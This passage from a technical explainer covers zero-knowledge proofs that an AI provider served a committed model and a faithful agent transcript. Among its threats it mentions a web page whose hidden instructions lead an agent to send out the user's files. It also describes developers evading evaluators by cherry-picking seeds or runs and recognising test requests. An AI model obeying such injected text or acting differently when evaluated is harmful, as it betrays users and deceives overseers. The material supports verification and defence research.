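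A wrong C differs from AB in at least one row, and the check misses it only if the errors in that row cancel when multiplied by r. If the entries of r are chosen at random from a field F, this happens with probability at most 1/|F|. The prover must commit to C before it learns r, since otherwise it could choose errors that cancel. For example, if r = (1, 2), it could replace the row (43, 50) with (45, 49), because both rows give 143 when multiplied by r.

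The evaluator can't run this check directly, because B holds the secret weights and A and C are intermediate values. Wang's system for DeepSeek-V3 puts a version of it inside the proof, using powers of one random number t. For 2 × 2 matrices with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the constraint is

C₀₀ + tC₀₁ + t²C₁₀ + t³C₁₁ = (A₀₀ + t²A₁₀)(B₀₀ + tB₀₁) + (A₀₁ + t²A₁₁)(B₁₀ + tB₁₁).

With t = 2, the left side is 635 and the right side is 13·17 + 18·23, also 635. The same proof hashes the entries of B and compares the result with the published hash of the weights, so the developer can't use a different matrix. Wang also reuses the part of the proof about B for later prompts. That part depends on t, so reuse is safe only if the developer can't exploit knowing t in advance. A developer that knew t = 2 could change the top row of C from (19, 22) to (21, 21), and both sides would still equal 635.

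### One round of sumcheck

Sumcheck does the same job with a verifier that never handles the matrices. It is the building block of GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol mentioned earlier, and Peng and colleagues note that many systems for neural networks use one or the other. Sumcheck starts by extending each matrix to a polynomial. For a 2 × 2 matrix M,

M(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)M₀₀ + (1 − u)v·M₀₁ + u(1 − v)M₁₀ + uv·M₁₁.

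When u and v are 0 or 1, this gives the entry in row u and column v, but u and v can now be any numbers. If C = AB, then for every u and v,

C(u, v) = A(u, 0)·B(0, v) + A(u, 1)·B(1, v).

The protocol checks this equation at one random point. For the matrices above, it goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks u = 2 and v = 3, and the prover claims that C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)·B(k, 3). Here A(2, k) = 5 + k and B(k, 3) = 8 + 2k, so g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
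3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is 100. The two values are 40 and 60.
4. The verifier picks a random k = 4 and computes g(4) = 144. The prover now has to show that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

Suppose the prover again changes 50 to 51, so that C(2, 3) becomes 106. The true polynomial adds up to 100 and would fail the third step, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 40 + 24k + 2k², which adds up to 106. At k = 4 this gives 168, but the true values of A and B still multiply to 144. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at k = 0. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a false claim passes the round with probability at most 2/|F|.

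Larger matrices need more rounds. If A has 4,096 columns, the sum has 4,096 terms. The column number takes 12 binary digits, and the proof uses one round for each digit. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial of degree 2 as three numbers, so it sends 36 numbers in total to reduce a claim about the matrix product to a claim about one value of A and one value of B.

The developer proves the value of B by opening the commitment to the weights at that point. A is the output of the previous stage, so its value becomes the starting claim for that stage. The proof therefore starts at the answer and works backwards to the prompt, which the verifier knows. The standard form of this proof requires the verifier to know the order of the stages. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) hides the architecture by proving these reductions inside a second zk-SNARK.

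Each number the verifier sees, such as 9 or 16, gives it an equation about the secret matrices. Sable does not hide these numbers, so it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A developer with secret weights has to hide the numbers, for instance with the random masking polynomials that Qu and colleagues suggest.

### Rounding, softmax and normalisation

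Division, square roots and exponentials have no direct form as additions and multiplications. Qu and colleagues have the developer supply the result as an extra secret value and prove only that it is right. An integer q is a/b rounded to the nearest whole number exactly when

0 ≤ 2a − b(2q − 1) < 2b.

In the earlier example, a is 4,440, b is 100 and q is 44, so the expression in the middle is 8,880 − 8,700 = 180, which lies between 0 and 199. If the prover claimed that q was 43, the expression would be 380, and a claim of 45 would make it −20, which in a finite field is the very large number p − 20.

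Proving that a number lies between 0 and 199 is a range check. A finite field has no natural notion of "less than", so the developer shows that the number appears in a public table of the allowed values. This is a lookup. In the method called LogUp, the prover states how often it used each table entry, and the verifier tests an equation between two sums of fractions at a random point α. If the secret values are 3, 3 and 1 and the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, the equation is

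1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 1) = 2/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 1).

A secret value of 5 would add 1/(α − 5) to the left side, and no table entry could match it. But p copies of that fraction add up to zero modulo p, so a prover could hide a bad value by repeating it p times. Large models need enough lookups to make this a real danger. One sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, needs about 700 billion lookups, and Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion. Sable therefore checks the lookups in batches of no more than 2³⁰.

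Some range checks need a table with more than four billion entries. zkGPT uses a lookup method called Lasso that splits such tables into small ones. For example, a 32-bit number can be split into four 8-bit pieces, each checked against a table of 256 entries.

Proving softmax requires several of these tools. Suppose a token's attention scores for two earlier tokens are 3 and 1. The developer subtracts each score from the larger one, which gives 0 and 2, and looks up e⁰ and e⁻² in a table that stores them in thousandths, as 1,000 and 135. It divides each value by their total, 1,135, to get shares of 881 and 119 thousandths, and uses range checks to prove that it rounded both shares correctly. It must also prove that 3 is the largest score, by showing that no difference is negative and at least one is zero.

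To normalise each row, the developer divides it by its root mean square. Wang does this with integers only. For the row (3, 5, 7, 8), the squares add up to 147, which is 4·36 + 3. The developer proves that 36 is the quotient and that the remainder, 3, is less than 4. After adding 1 to the quotient for numerical stability, the developer proves that the root, rounded down, is 6 because 6² ≤ 37 < 7².

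For the activation function, a developer can use another table or a polynomial approximation. Qu and colleagues use a polynomial for GeLU, GPT-2's activation function. They also merge neighbouring steps so that the developer rounds once instead of twice. This removes nearly 30% of the rounding constraints in attention, and the result is never further from the exact value than it would be with two roundings.

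*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) tested how much each of these approximations harms nine language models. Reducing the precision of intermediate values did much more harm than reducing the precision of weights. Lookup tables could do more damage than either, even when the matrix products stayed accurate. In several large models, the inverse square root in normalisation caused the most damage, and a larger table for that step alone restored nearly all the lost quality. The simulation kept some operations in floating point, including the attention scores and the averaging of values, so the losses could be larger in a model that uses integers throughout.

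### The proved model and the served model

Providers normally serve models in floating point, so a proof about an integer version of a model doesn't apply to the one they serve. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 added from left to right is 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. Solberg explains that the order depends on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. If the difference in rounding changes one token, the text after it changes too.

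*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* compared repeated outputs from nine models at seven providers and found that how closely they matched varied widely. On average, 98.7% of characters matched for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Providers can remove this variation. The same paper cites EigenAI, a system that reproduced outputs bit for bit on fixed hardware. But a developer would still have to prove every floating-point rounding, and Yoon and colleagues found that this could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

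The alternative is to define an exact integer model and serve it to customers. Solberg does this for Qwen2.5-32B, specifying every rounding step. On passages from Wikipedia, the integer model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Results on standard tests are closer. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

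An integer model can therefore be about as capable as the original and still give different answers. If mismatches were independent, two models that agree at 86.3% of positions would produce the same 20-token reply only about 5% of the time. An honest developer that served the floating-point model and tried to prove its replies with the integer one would fail most challenges. The evaluator could allow some mismatches, as an optional mode of Anthropic's FlashProve does, but a dishonest developer could then hide a substitution within the allowance.

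In the running example, the evaluator should therefore test the integer model, and the developer should serve that same model to everyone. The model commitment has to fix the integer weights, and the architecture f has to include the scales, lookup tables and rounding rules. Solberg points out that the original floating-point model is not part of the statement. If the model is open, anyone can repeat the conversion and recompute the commitment. If the weights are secret, an evaluator that tested only the floating-point version would have to trust the developer that the two models are related.

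### Fixing the random choices

Chat services often draw each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can give many valid replies. A statement that leaves out the random numbers would let the developer choose which reply to prove. Suppose the evaluator asks for attack code, and the model writes it one time in ten and refuses otherwise. The developer could try several seeds (the starting values for the random draws) and prove a refusal every time.

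The statement therefore becomes y = f(W, x, s), where s is a seed the developer did not choose. Sable derives it from a random number the client sends. Each draw is then a calculation the developer can prove. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 500, 300 and 200 thousandths, and the seed produces the number 620. The running totals are 500, 800 and 1,000, so the draw must give the second token, and the developer proves that 500 ≤ 620 < 800.

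For unannounced challenges, every client would have to send such a number. If only the evaluator sent one, the developer could recognise the evaluator's requests and use the committed model only for them.

The statement must also specify when the reply ends. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short passes as a complete, shorter reply. Sable includes the stopping rule in the statement, so a proof covers the whole reply.

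### An agent's run in one proof

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to a tool, software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The transcript is the complete record of the run.

Even when the agent's loop runs on the user's own device, the provider usually runs the model and often some of the tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkAgent* that a dishonest provider can therefore substitute another model, or invent a tool result to steer what the agent does next. Earlier proofs covered only the transformer's computation for a single inference. zkGPT, for example, takes the matrix of numbers that enters the first layer as given, so its proof doesn't show that the matrix came from the prompt. zkAgent also proves the steps that turn tokens into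 numbers, encode their positions, and turn the model's final numbers into the next token.

A simple way to prove a long reply is to make one proof for each token. If each proof processes the whole text up to that point, a 512-token transcript requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 token positions. zkAgent processes 512, because the model's causal attention mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore computes the same numbers for the tenth token whether the text stops there or continues to 512 tokens.

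In a short example transcript, a user asks how many lines a file has, the model writes "count main.py", the tool returns "212", and the model writes "It has 212 lines". The prover runs the model once over the finished text, which gives a predicted next token at every position. The proof checks only the tokens the model wrote against these predictions. It doesn't check tokens from the user or the tool this way, and the tool's text needs separate evidence.

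*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise checks a finished output sequence for GPT-2 and Gemma 3. According to the paper, rebuilding the generation process inside the proof would need either a circuit that grows with the square of the sequence's length or a computationally intensive simulation of computer memory. zkAgent extends this kind of proof to tool calls.

Checking the whole text in a single pass requires quantisation scales that don't depend on later tokens. If a layer's scale depended on the largest value in the whole text, a large value at token 400 would change the integers for token 10, and the single pass would no longer match the original run. Fixing the scales in advance from sample prompts avoids this, but an unusual prompt could then produce a value outside the expected range, and an honest developer would be unable to prove its answer. zkAgent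 instead sets its scales from the model's weights. According to Wang and colleagues, this makes them independent of the input and ensures that an honest prover can always complete the proof.

### Where the tool results come from

zkAgent links each tool result to a smaller proof of its origin, using one of two methods.

When the result comes from a website, zkTLS is used to prove it. TLS encrypts web traffic and authenticates the server. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a zkTLS proof as showing that the connection was set up correctly with a server holding a valid certificate, and that certain data appeared in the server's response. The rest of the response and the encryption keys stay secret. For example, an agent could prove that a weather site reported 14 degrees without revealing the account it used.

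An ordinary recording of the session would not prove what the server sent, because the client holds the same session keys as the server and could have written both sides of it. Practical designs add another party that joins or observes the connection. For example, *VET Your Agent* (2025), a framework for authenticating agents' outputs, accepts web sessions that a notary has certified.

When the provider runs the tool, it can use a zkVM, a virtual machine that proves a particular program turned a given input into a given output. This suits a calculator or a script that counts lines. The proof becomes part of zkAgent's single proof of the whole run.

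Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds. Wang and colleagues calculate that their prover is 767 times faster than zkGPT's on this task and that checking is 10,384 times faster, down from 4,361 seconds. Much of this gain probably comes from replacing hundreds of separate proofs with one. They also proved a complete run of a coding assistant, including its tool calls, in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

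These are the developers' own measurements. Wang and colleagues have submitted the paper to USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, and a co-author's page lists it as under review.

### What a transcript proof leaves open

A proof of where a tool result came from doesn't show that the result is true. If the weather site reports the wrong temperature, the proof shows only that the site sent it. Gopalakrishna calls the general problem the source-integrity gap. A zkVM proof similarly shows that the line counter ran correctly on a file, but not that the file was the one the user meant.

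The proof also does not show that the agent behaved well. A web page might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to send the user's files elsewhere. If the model followed them, a valid proof would confirm that it read the page and wrote the request. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same limit for proofs that an agent's message follows a policy, since a hallucinated or malicious result passes if it meets the encoded rules.

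A developer could also run the agent ten times, with slightly different web results each time, and produce a proof for only the most flattering run. Requiring the developer to commit to every run as it happens would limit this problem. The agent might also have used a tool through a channel that the transcript doesn't record, and the proof can't reveal such use.

A proof that a program is safe doesn't show that the agent now answering is running that program, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. zkAgent avoids part of this problem because its proof covers a particular run, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything about later runs.

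*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* shows that if one agent in a chain can't be verified, checks on later agents confirm only that they processed its output correctly. In zkAgent's terms, a tool that is itself an agent needs its own transcript proof, because a zkTLS proof of its reply would show which server sent the text but not which model wrote it.

### Who can check an agent proof

Wang and colleagues call zkAgent a SNARK, and their abstract mentions neither a designated verifier nor a secret verification key. Its proofs therefore seem to be publicly verifiable, like zkGPT's proofs, which Qu and colleagues say anyone can download and check.

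A leaked public proof of an agent's run can expose more than a proof of a single answer. A coding assistant's transcript may contain a customer's source code, error messages and passwords. The proof would authenticate all of it, and the zkTLS evidence would also confirm what outside websites sent.

The existing designated-verifier proposal for agents, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, covers much less. It uses a designated-verifier SNARK to show that a recorded output resembles the output of a second run, without revealing either text. It doesn't prove the model's computation, so someone still has to run the declared model again. Because prose varies between runs, the paper requires only 10% of characters to match, compared with 98% for code. It reports an average match of 11.4% between different providers' models and describes this as well below the threshold, but 11.4% is above the 10%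 required for prose. An average substitute model would therefore pass a prose check on that measure alone. The paper's replay checks add three more similarity measures, which should catch some substitutions.

A developer could instead wrap zkAgent's proof with the OR construction described earlier. The evaluator could then forge a proof of any run, including tool results that no website sent. Nobody appears to have built this, but zkAgent's short checking time makes it plausible, although time is only a rough guide to the number of constraints the check would need.

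The developer must also keep evidence from the tools, such as a notary's signed record of a web session, as a secret input to the wrapped proof, along with the model's weights. If the developer handed over such a record separately, the evaluator could pass it on, and it would convince anyone who trusted the notary.

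## What has to be trusted

A valid proof is good evidence only if the setup was honest, certain mathematical problems are hard, the hash function behaves as expected, the software is correct, and each key and commitment belongs to the right party. If one of these assumptions fails, the evaluator may accept a false claim or the developer's secrets may leak.

### Who runs the setup

Groth16's public parameters come from secret numbers, and anyone who knows those numbers can forge proofs. The check on a Groth16 proof tests the equation

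A·B = αβ + L + D·δ.

The proof's three elements encode the numbers A, B and D. The values α, β and δ are secrets from the setup, and L depends on the public inputs and the secrets. A prover who doesn't know the secrets needs a valid witness to satisfy the equation, but one who knows them can pick any A and B and solve for D, producing a proof that passes even if the claim behind L is false. For example, if α = 3, β = 5, δ = 7 and L = 20, with all arithmetic modulo 101, a forger who picks A = 10 and B = 4 gets 40 = 15 + 20 + 7D, so D = 44.

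A developer that knew the secret numbers used in the setup could make the evaluator accept any claim, even a false one. The simplest protection is for the evaluator to run the setup and keep the numbers to itself. The evaluator can then forge proofs, and forged Groth16 proofs have the same distribution as genuine ones. This makes even Groth16, an ordinary zk-SNARK, non-transferable, as long as outsiders know that the evaluator ran the setup alone.

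This arrangement puts the developer at risk instead, because a dishonest evaluator could choose parameters that expose the developer's secrets. In the toy example with encrypted queries, the developer's secrets were 5 and 7, and an extra random number masked the first answer. If the evaluator encrypts a weight of 1 for the first secret and 0 for everything else, including the mask, the first answer is 5, which is the first secret. The developer can't detect this because it sees only ciphertexts.

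Copying a whole model this way would be slow. Four answers of 256 bits each can hold at most 128 eight-bit weights, so a model with a billion weights would take about eight million dishonest setups. A short secret, such as a hidden instruction that the developer adds to every prompt, would be much easier to steal.

### Checking the evaluator's parameters

A system has subversion zero knowledge if its proofs reveal nothing even when the verifier chose the parameters maliciously. It has subversion soundness if the prover cannot prove falsehoods even when the prover chose them. *Fast and Designated-verifier Friendly zk-SNARKs in the BPK Model*, by Zhu, Song and Deng, reports that Bellare and colleagues showed in 2016 that no system can have both. A developer that chose the parameters could keep the trapdoor and use it to run the zero-knowledge simulator and prove falsehoods. A designated-verifier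 system can do without subversion soundness, because the evaluator generates the parameters and has no reason to cheat itself.

Zhu and colleagues work in the bare public-key model, which has no trusted third party. The verifier posts its public key in a public file before any proving starts. In this scheme the key includes the proof parameters, and the prover checks that the key is well formed before using it.

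Earlier versions of Groth16 for this model use pairings for that check. A pairing lets the developer test whether one encoded number is the product of two others without decoding any of them. In the encrypted-query version, the parameters are ciphertexts, which pairings don't work on, so Zhu and colleagues have the evaluator attach Schnorr-style proofs that the parameters have the right structure.

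For example, the parameters include g raised to successive powers of a secret x. In the small group from the Schnorr example, with g = 2 and x = 3, the first three are 2³ = 8, 2⁹ = 6 and 2²⁷ = 9. To show that the third value is correct, the evaluator proves that the same exponent, x² = 9, turns 2 into 6 and 8 into 9.

1. The evaluator picks a random number, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴ = 2.
2. It hashes the statement and these two values to get a challenge, say 3.
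3. It computes the response 3·9 + 4 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11.
4. The developer checks that 2⁹ = 6³·16, where both sides are 6, and that 8⁹ = 9³·2, where both sides are 9.

Zhu and colleagues combine many such proofs into a fixed number, so the parameters grow by only a few elements. In a faster version, the evaluator also does some of the developer's arithmetic and proves that the results are correct. The times below were measured on a laptop for a circuit with 2²⁰ multiplication gates.

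| | Pairing checks | Schnorr-style proofs | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator generates the parameters | 94 s | 235 s | 235 s |
| Developer checks them | 27.9 s | 27.6 s | 24.2 s |
| Developer makes one proof | 14.3 s | 14.3 s | 14.3 s |

The check takes longer than a proof, but the developer needs to do it only once for each set of parameters. These measurements are for the publicly verifiable version. Zhu and colleagues argue that their method also applies directly to encrypted parameters, but they didn't test this.

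### Setups without a secret

Hash-based systems such as Aurora avoid the problem because their setup is transparent, meaning it uses only public choices. When such a system is combined with Li and Zhang's OR gate, the only secret besides the developer's data is the evaluator's own key. Updatable setups are a compromise in which anyone can mix their own randomness into the parameters, and the result is safe if at least one contributor was honest. The developer and the evaluator could each contribute once.

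Both options have drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues note that these systems still have longer proofs or slower checks than Groth16. Liang, Hu and colleagues surveyed more than 40 zk-SNARKs in *SoK* and found that none combines constant-size proofs, proving time proportional to the size of the computation, a transparent setup and resistance to quantum computers.

An honest setup can also become unsafe later, for instance if the evaluator's verdicts reveal its queries through the key-reuse attack described earlier.

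### Which problems have to be hard

| Family | What must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer | Secret setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based, such as Groth16 | Recovering exponents in certain elliptic-curve groups | Breaks soundness | Yes |
| Lattice-based designated-verifier | Solving linear equations with small errors, and doing anything but addition on the ciphertexts | No efficient attack known on the equations | Yes |
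| Hash-based, such as Aurora | Finding two inputs with the same hash | Speeds up attacks, but longer hashes compensate | No |

A soundness failure harms the evaluator. A developer with a large quantum computer could calculate Groth16's secret numbers from the public parameters and then forge proofs as in the example above. But a proof the evaluator accepted before any such machine existed remains good evidence.

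The weights have to stay secret long after a proof is made, because someone can store the proof and attack it decades later. Groth16's zero-knowledge property doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, so even an attacker with a future quantum computer would learn nothing about the weights from an old proof made with honestly generated parameters. Where zero knowledge does depend on a hard problem, the developer needs that problem to stay hard for as long as the weights are valuable.

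For lattice systems, the doubtful assumption is the addition-only one, which Ahmadi and colleagues dispute. The model commitment needs a separate assumption. If C is a Pedersen commitment, a developer with a quantum computer could make it match different weights, so a hash-based commitment is safer for a model that will be in service for many years.

### A program that predicts its own challenge

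Cryptographers had long known that the Fiat–Shamir method is unsafe for some specially designed protocols, whichever real hash function is used. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that it can also fail for natural protocols based on GKR, the layer-by-layer method that many neural-network provers use. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call the result particularly alarming because it threatens several recent proof systems, including some that secure blockchains.

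A circuit with two outputs, y₀ and y₁, illustrates the idea behind the attack. As in the sumcheck example, the verifier extends the outputs to a polynomial, (1 − r)y₀ + r·y₁, and checks it at one random point r. If the developer claims that both outputs are 0, the polynomial should be 0 at r.

The cheating developer designs a circuit that computes the Fiat–Shamir hash to get r, then outputs r and r − 1. If r is 4, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the polynomial is (1 − 4)·4 + 4·3 = 0. The same cancellation happens for every r. The claim that both outputs are 0 is false, since r and r − 1 can't both be 0, but the developer can complete the rest of the proof honestly and the check will pass.

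To predict r, the circuit needs everything that goes into the hash: a digest of the circuit, the claimed outputs, and the prover's commitment to its secret inputs. The developer can supply the digest as one of the secret inputs, and the circuit can compute the commitment from those inputs.

The attack requires the cheating prover to choose the computation, which must be complex enough to evaluate the hash. A developer proving y = f(W, x) for an agreed transformer architecture has much less freedom, since it controls only the weights. Weights can in principle make a network compute almost anything, so fixing the architecture is not a complete defence. But the developer would have to commit to those weights in advance, and the model would also have to do well in the evaluator's tests.

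The tools in an agent's run are more exposed, because a zkVM proves whatever program the provider gives it. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to statements that software generates by running a program, and shows that variants of Aurora and another system, Spartan, are vulnerable. The attack works when the prover can prepare a convincing transcript before the hash has fixed the statement. Fenzi's remedy for this case is to derive the first challenge from a hash of the generated constraints instead of the program, which makes the proof provably as sound as an ordinary one about those constraints.

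### Replies to the attack

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested restricting circuits so that they can't compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical, since hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems are built for large computations.

They propose putting a puzzle between the prover's commitment and the challenge:

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message, which produces a puzzle.
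2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the circuit has.
3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution to get the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the solution, which is quick, and then checks the proof as usual.

A circuit can't predict the challenge because it is too small to solve the puzzle. The developer can't add the solution to the secret inputs either, since that would change the commitment and therefore the puzzle. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would not be hard enough, because a lucky guess can solve one immediately.

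Arnon and Yogev prove their method secure only for three-message protocols and in an idealised model of the hash. They leave protocols with more rounds for future work, and proofs about neural networks usually have many rounds. The puzzle must also take more steps than the circuit has gates, so for a large model it would add a substantial computation.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), called the vulnerable situations highly contrived and did not expect practical attacks to follow. But he added that the result makes it impossible to prove Fiat–Shamir secure in general. Particular constructions can still be proved secure. Ganesh and Weiss, in *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (2026), do this for a class of multi-round proofs without treating the hash as a perfectly random function.

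### Letting the evaluator choose the challenges

A designated verifier can avoid the attack by choosing the challenges itself in a live session. In the two-output example, the developer then has to fix the outputs before the evaluator picks r. For any two outputs that aren't both 0, at most one value of r makes the polynomial 0, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1/|F|. VOLE proofs already rely on a secret that the evaluator chooses. Encrypted-query proofs don't use Fiat–Shamir either, except where the evaluator uses it to prove that its parameters are well formed.

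Live challenges bring back two risks for the developer. One is the hidden co-verifier, which the OR statement guards against.

The other risk is that the evaluator picks challenges that reveal secrets. In the sumcheck example, the developer had to reveal the value of its weight matrix B at a point the evaluator chose. At the point (0, 1), that value is 6, one of the weights. Random masking can hide the value, but some masking methods work only if the evaluator chooses its challenges at random. The two parties can guarantee this by choosing each challenge together. The evaluator commits to a random number, the developer then sends another, and the challenge is their sum.

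### How many bits of security

Hash-based proofs have a separate problem with the mathematics behind their security levels. The prover commits to a long list of numbers that should lie on a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier reads a few entries at random. FRI, the test that Aurora and many other systems use, repeatedly combines lists with random weights until the result is short enough to check.

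If a list differs from every valid one in at least a fraction d of its entries, each random reading misses the problem with probability at most 1 − d. The larger the d a test can rely on, the fewer readings it needs. Mathematicians have proved results for d up to about 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the polynomial's degree divided by the length of the list. Designers have often assumed a much higher limit, close to 1 − ρ, which allows fewer readings and shorter proofs.

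That assumption rests on proximity-gap conjectures. Roughly, these are conjectures that for any two lists f₀ and f₁, either every combination f₀ + z·f₁ is close to a valid list or very few are. If too many combinations of bad lists were close to valid ones, a cheating prover would be more likely to get a z that lets it pass.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved three conjectures of this kind, which support FRI and the related tests DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. zkSecurity, a company that publishes research on such systems, counted six related papers in one week, three of which disproved the main conjecture. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simple counterexample that works when d is within roughly 1/log n of the limit 1 − ρ, where n is the length of the list.

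As a simplified example, let ρ be ¼ and suppose a designer wants 128 bits of security, meaning that a false proof passes with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. For a list of 2²⁰ entries, 1/log n is about 0.05, ignoring constant factors.

| Value of d | Chance that one reading misses | Readings for 128 bits | Security with 64 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, the conjectured limit | 0.25 | 64 | 128 bits |
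| 0.70, slightly below it | 0.30 | 74 | 111 bits |
| 0.50, the proven limit | 0.50 | 128 | 64 bits |

A system designed for the conjectured limit would therefore lose some of its claimed security, but the counterexamples don't make it easy to break. A summary of a Zero Knowledge podcast episode similarly describes the results as slightly degrading conjectural security. The evaluator would bear any harm, but can ask for more readings, which make the proof longer. Relying only on the proven limit would double the number of readings in this example.

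### Missing constraints

A zk-SNARK proves only that the constraints the programmer wrote are satisfied, so a single missing constraint can make false statements provable. Suppose the programmer implements Li and Zhang's OR gate but omits the constraint xz = 0 from its equality test, leaving only z = 1 − xv. If the two numbers being compared differ by x = 4, the developer, who is the prover, can choose v = 0. This gives z = 1, and the circuit treats the numbers as equal. The developer could then pass the key check without the evaluator's key and prove any claim.

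Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a missing constraint, because an honest prover's values satisfy it anyway and the proof still passes. To find the mistake, a tester has to try to prove a false result using values that violate the missing constraint but satisfy the others.

Such errors are common. Liang and colleagues report hundreds of vulnerabilities that arose because programmers misunderstood the special languages used to write circuits. The verifier's code can be wrong too. In one system, the verifier computed its last challenge without including part of the proof, which let a malicious prover forge a proof for any public input. A security audit uncovered the flaw, and the developers fixed it.

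Missing constraints mainly harm the evaluator, while mistakes in the masking can expose the developer's weights. Designated-verifier systems also get less scrutiny in use than public proofs, which anyone can re-check with different software. When verification requires a secret key, only the evaluator would notice a suspicious proof.

### What formal verification has covered

Formal verification means writing a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean, so that a small program called a kernel can check every step. Unlike testing, it covers every possible input, but only for the property someone has written down.

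*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applied formal verification to eight pieces of code from Plonky3, a toolkit for hash-based proofs, and RISC Zero, a zkVM. These included finite-field arithmetic, FRI's combining step, polynomial evaluation and a check on hash-based commitments. Software translated the Rust code into Lean, and the researchers then proved that the translation matched a mathematical definition.

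An AI system called Aleph completed two of the proofs, both about a function that sets how much FRI shrinks a list in each round. They show that the result never exceeds the allowed maximum or goes past the target size. The kernel re-checks every step, so a mistake by Aleph can't make a false theorem pass. People still had to choose the specifications and handle the harder algebra.

This work covers important components, but not a whole proof system or a neural network's circuit. The translation is another weak point. Klaus and colleagues use two translation tools, and they report that independent researchers found cases where one of the tools changes the meaning of the Rust code. Klaus and colleagues avoided those cases, but their method doesn't yet cover Rust code marked "unsafe", where the compiler's usual guarantees don't hold.

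Formal verification has also caught an error in a published claim. The company Succinct used Anthropic's Claude to write Lean proofs for VEIL, a method of adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs that rests on about 30 pages of new mathematics. Dalal explains in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that Succinct had claimed one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that simulated transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Lean rejected the claim because the two distributions are extremely close but not identical, and even that holds only if the verifier follows the rules. Dalal notes that the error makes no difference in practice, because VEIL uses Fiat–Shamir.

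The definitions caused more trouble than the proofs. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists", which can turn "every verifier has a simulator" into "one simulator works for every verifier". It also defined cheating provers that had less information than a real attacker would. The kernel can't detect such mistakes, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem still passes. Someone has to read the definitions, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol. The same limitation applies to the Lean proofs for Anthropic's FlashProve.

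For the running example, a complete verification would have to show that the circuit computes f exactly, that the verifier accepts only valid proofs, and that the compiled programs match the verified code. The evaluator would still need other evidence that f is the model it tested.

### Whose model and whose key

Because a proof doesn't link C to a product name, the evaluator may approve one model while customers use another. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing a signed and dated statement that C is the commitment for a named product. The evaluator can then check that C matches the commitment it used during testing, and customers can challenge the live service under the same C. Signing C doesn't make later proofs transferable, because the signature doesn't cover any prompt, answer or test result.

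The developer also has to be sure that the public key it uses belongs to the evaluator. If a competitor passes off its own key as the evaluator's, the developer will make proofs that convince the competitor. The bare public-key model doesn't prevent this, because its public file lists keys without confirming who owns them.

The evaluator is also at risk if its software accepts whatever public key arrives with a proof. The developer could generate a new key pair, put its public key in the statement, and prove that "the claim is true, or I know the secret key for this public key" even if the claim is false. The evaluator's software must compare the public key in each proof with its own. The two parties can exchange C and the public key in person, or read out short hashes of them over a trusted channel. Splitting the secret key among several evaluators would make it harder to steal.

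### A signed statement from a chip

Hardware attestation offers a different way to show which software is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for protecting model weights and customers' data, which Anthropic developed with the company Pattern Labs:

1. As a server starts, a chip called a trusted platform module hashes each stage of the software.
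2. The chip reports a final hash, which shows whether the server is running the approved code with debugging turned off.
3. A separate key server checks this report and releases the decryption keys only if it is correct.
4. A small program called the loader uses the keys to decrypt the weights and prompts and pass them to the processor that runs the model.

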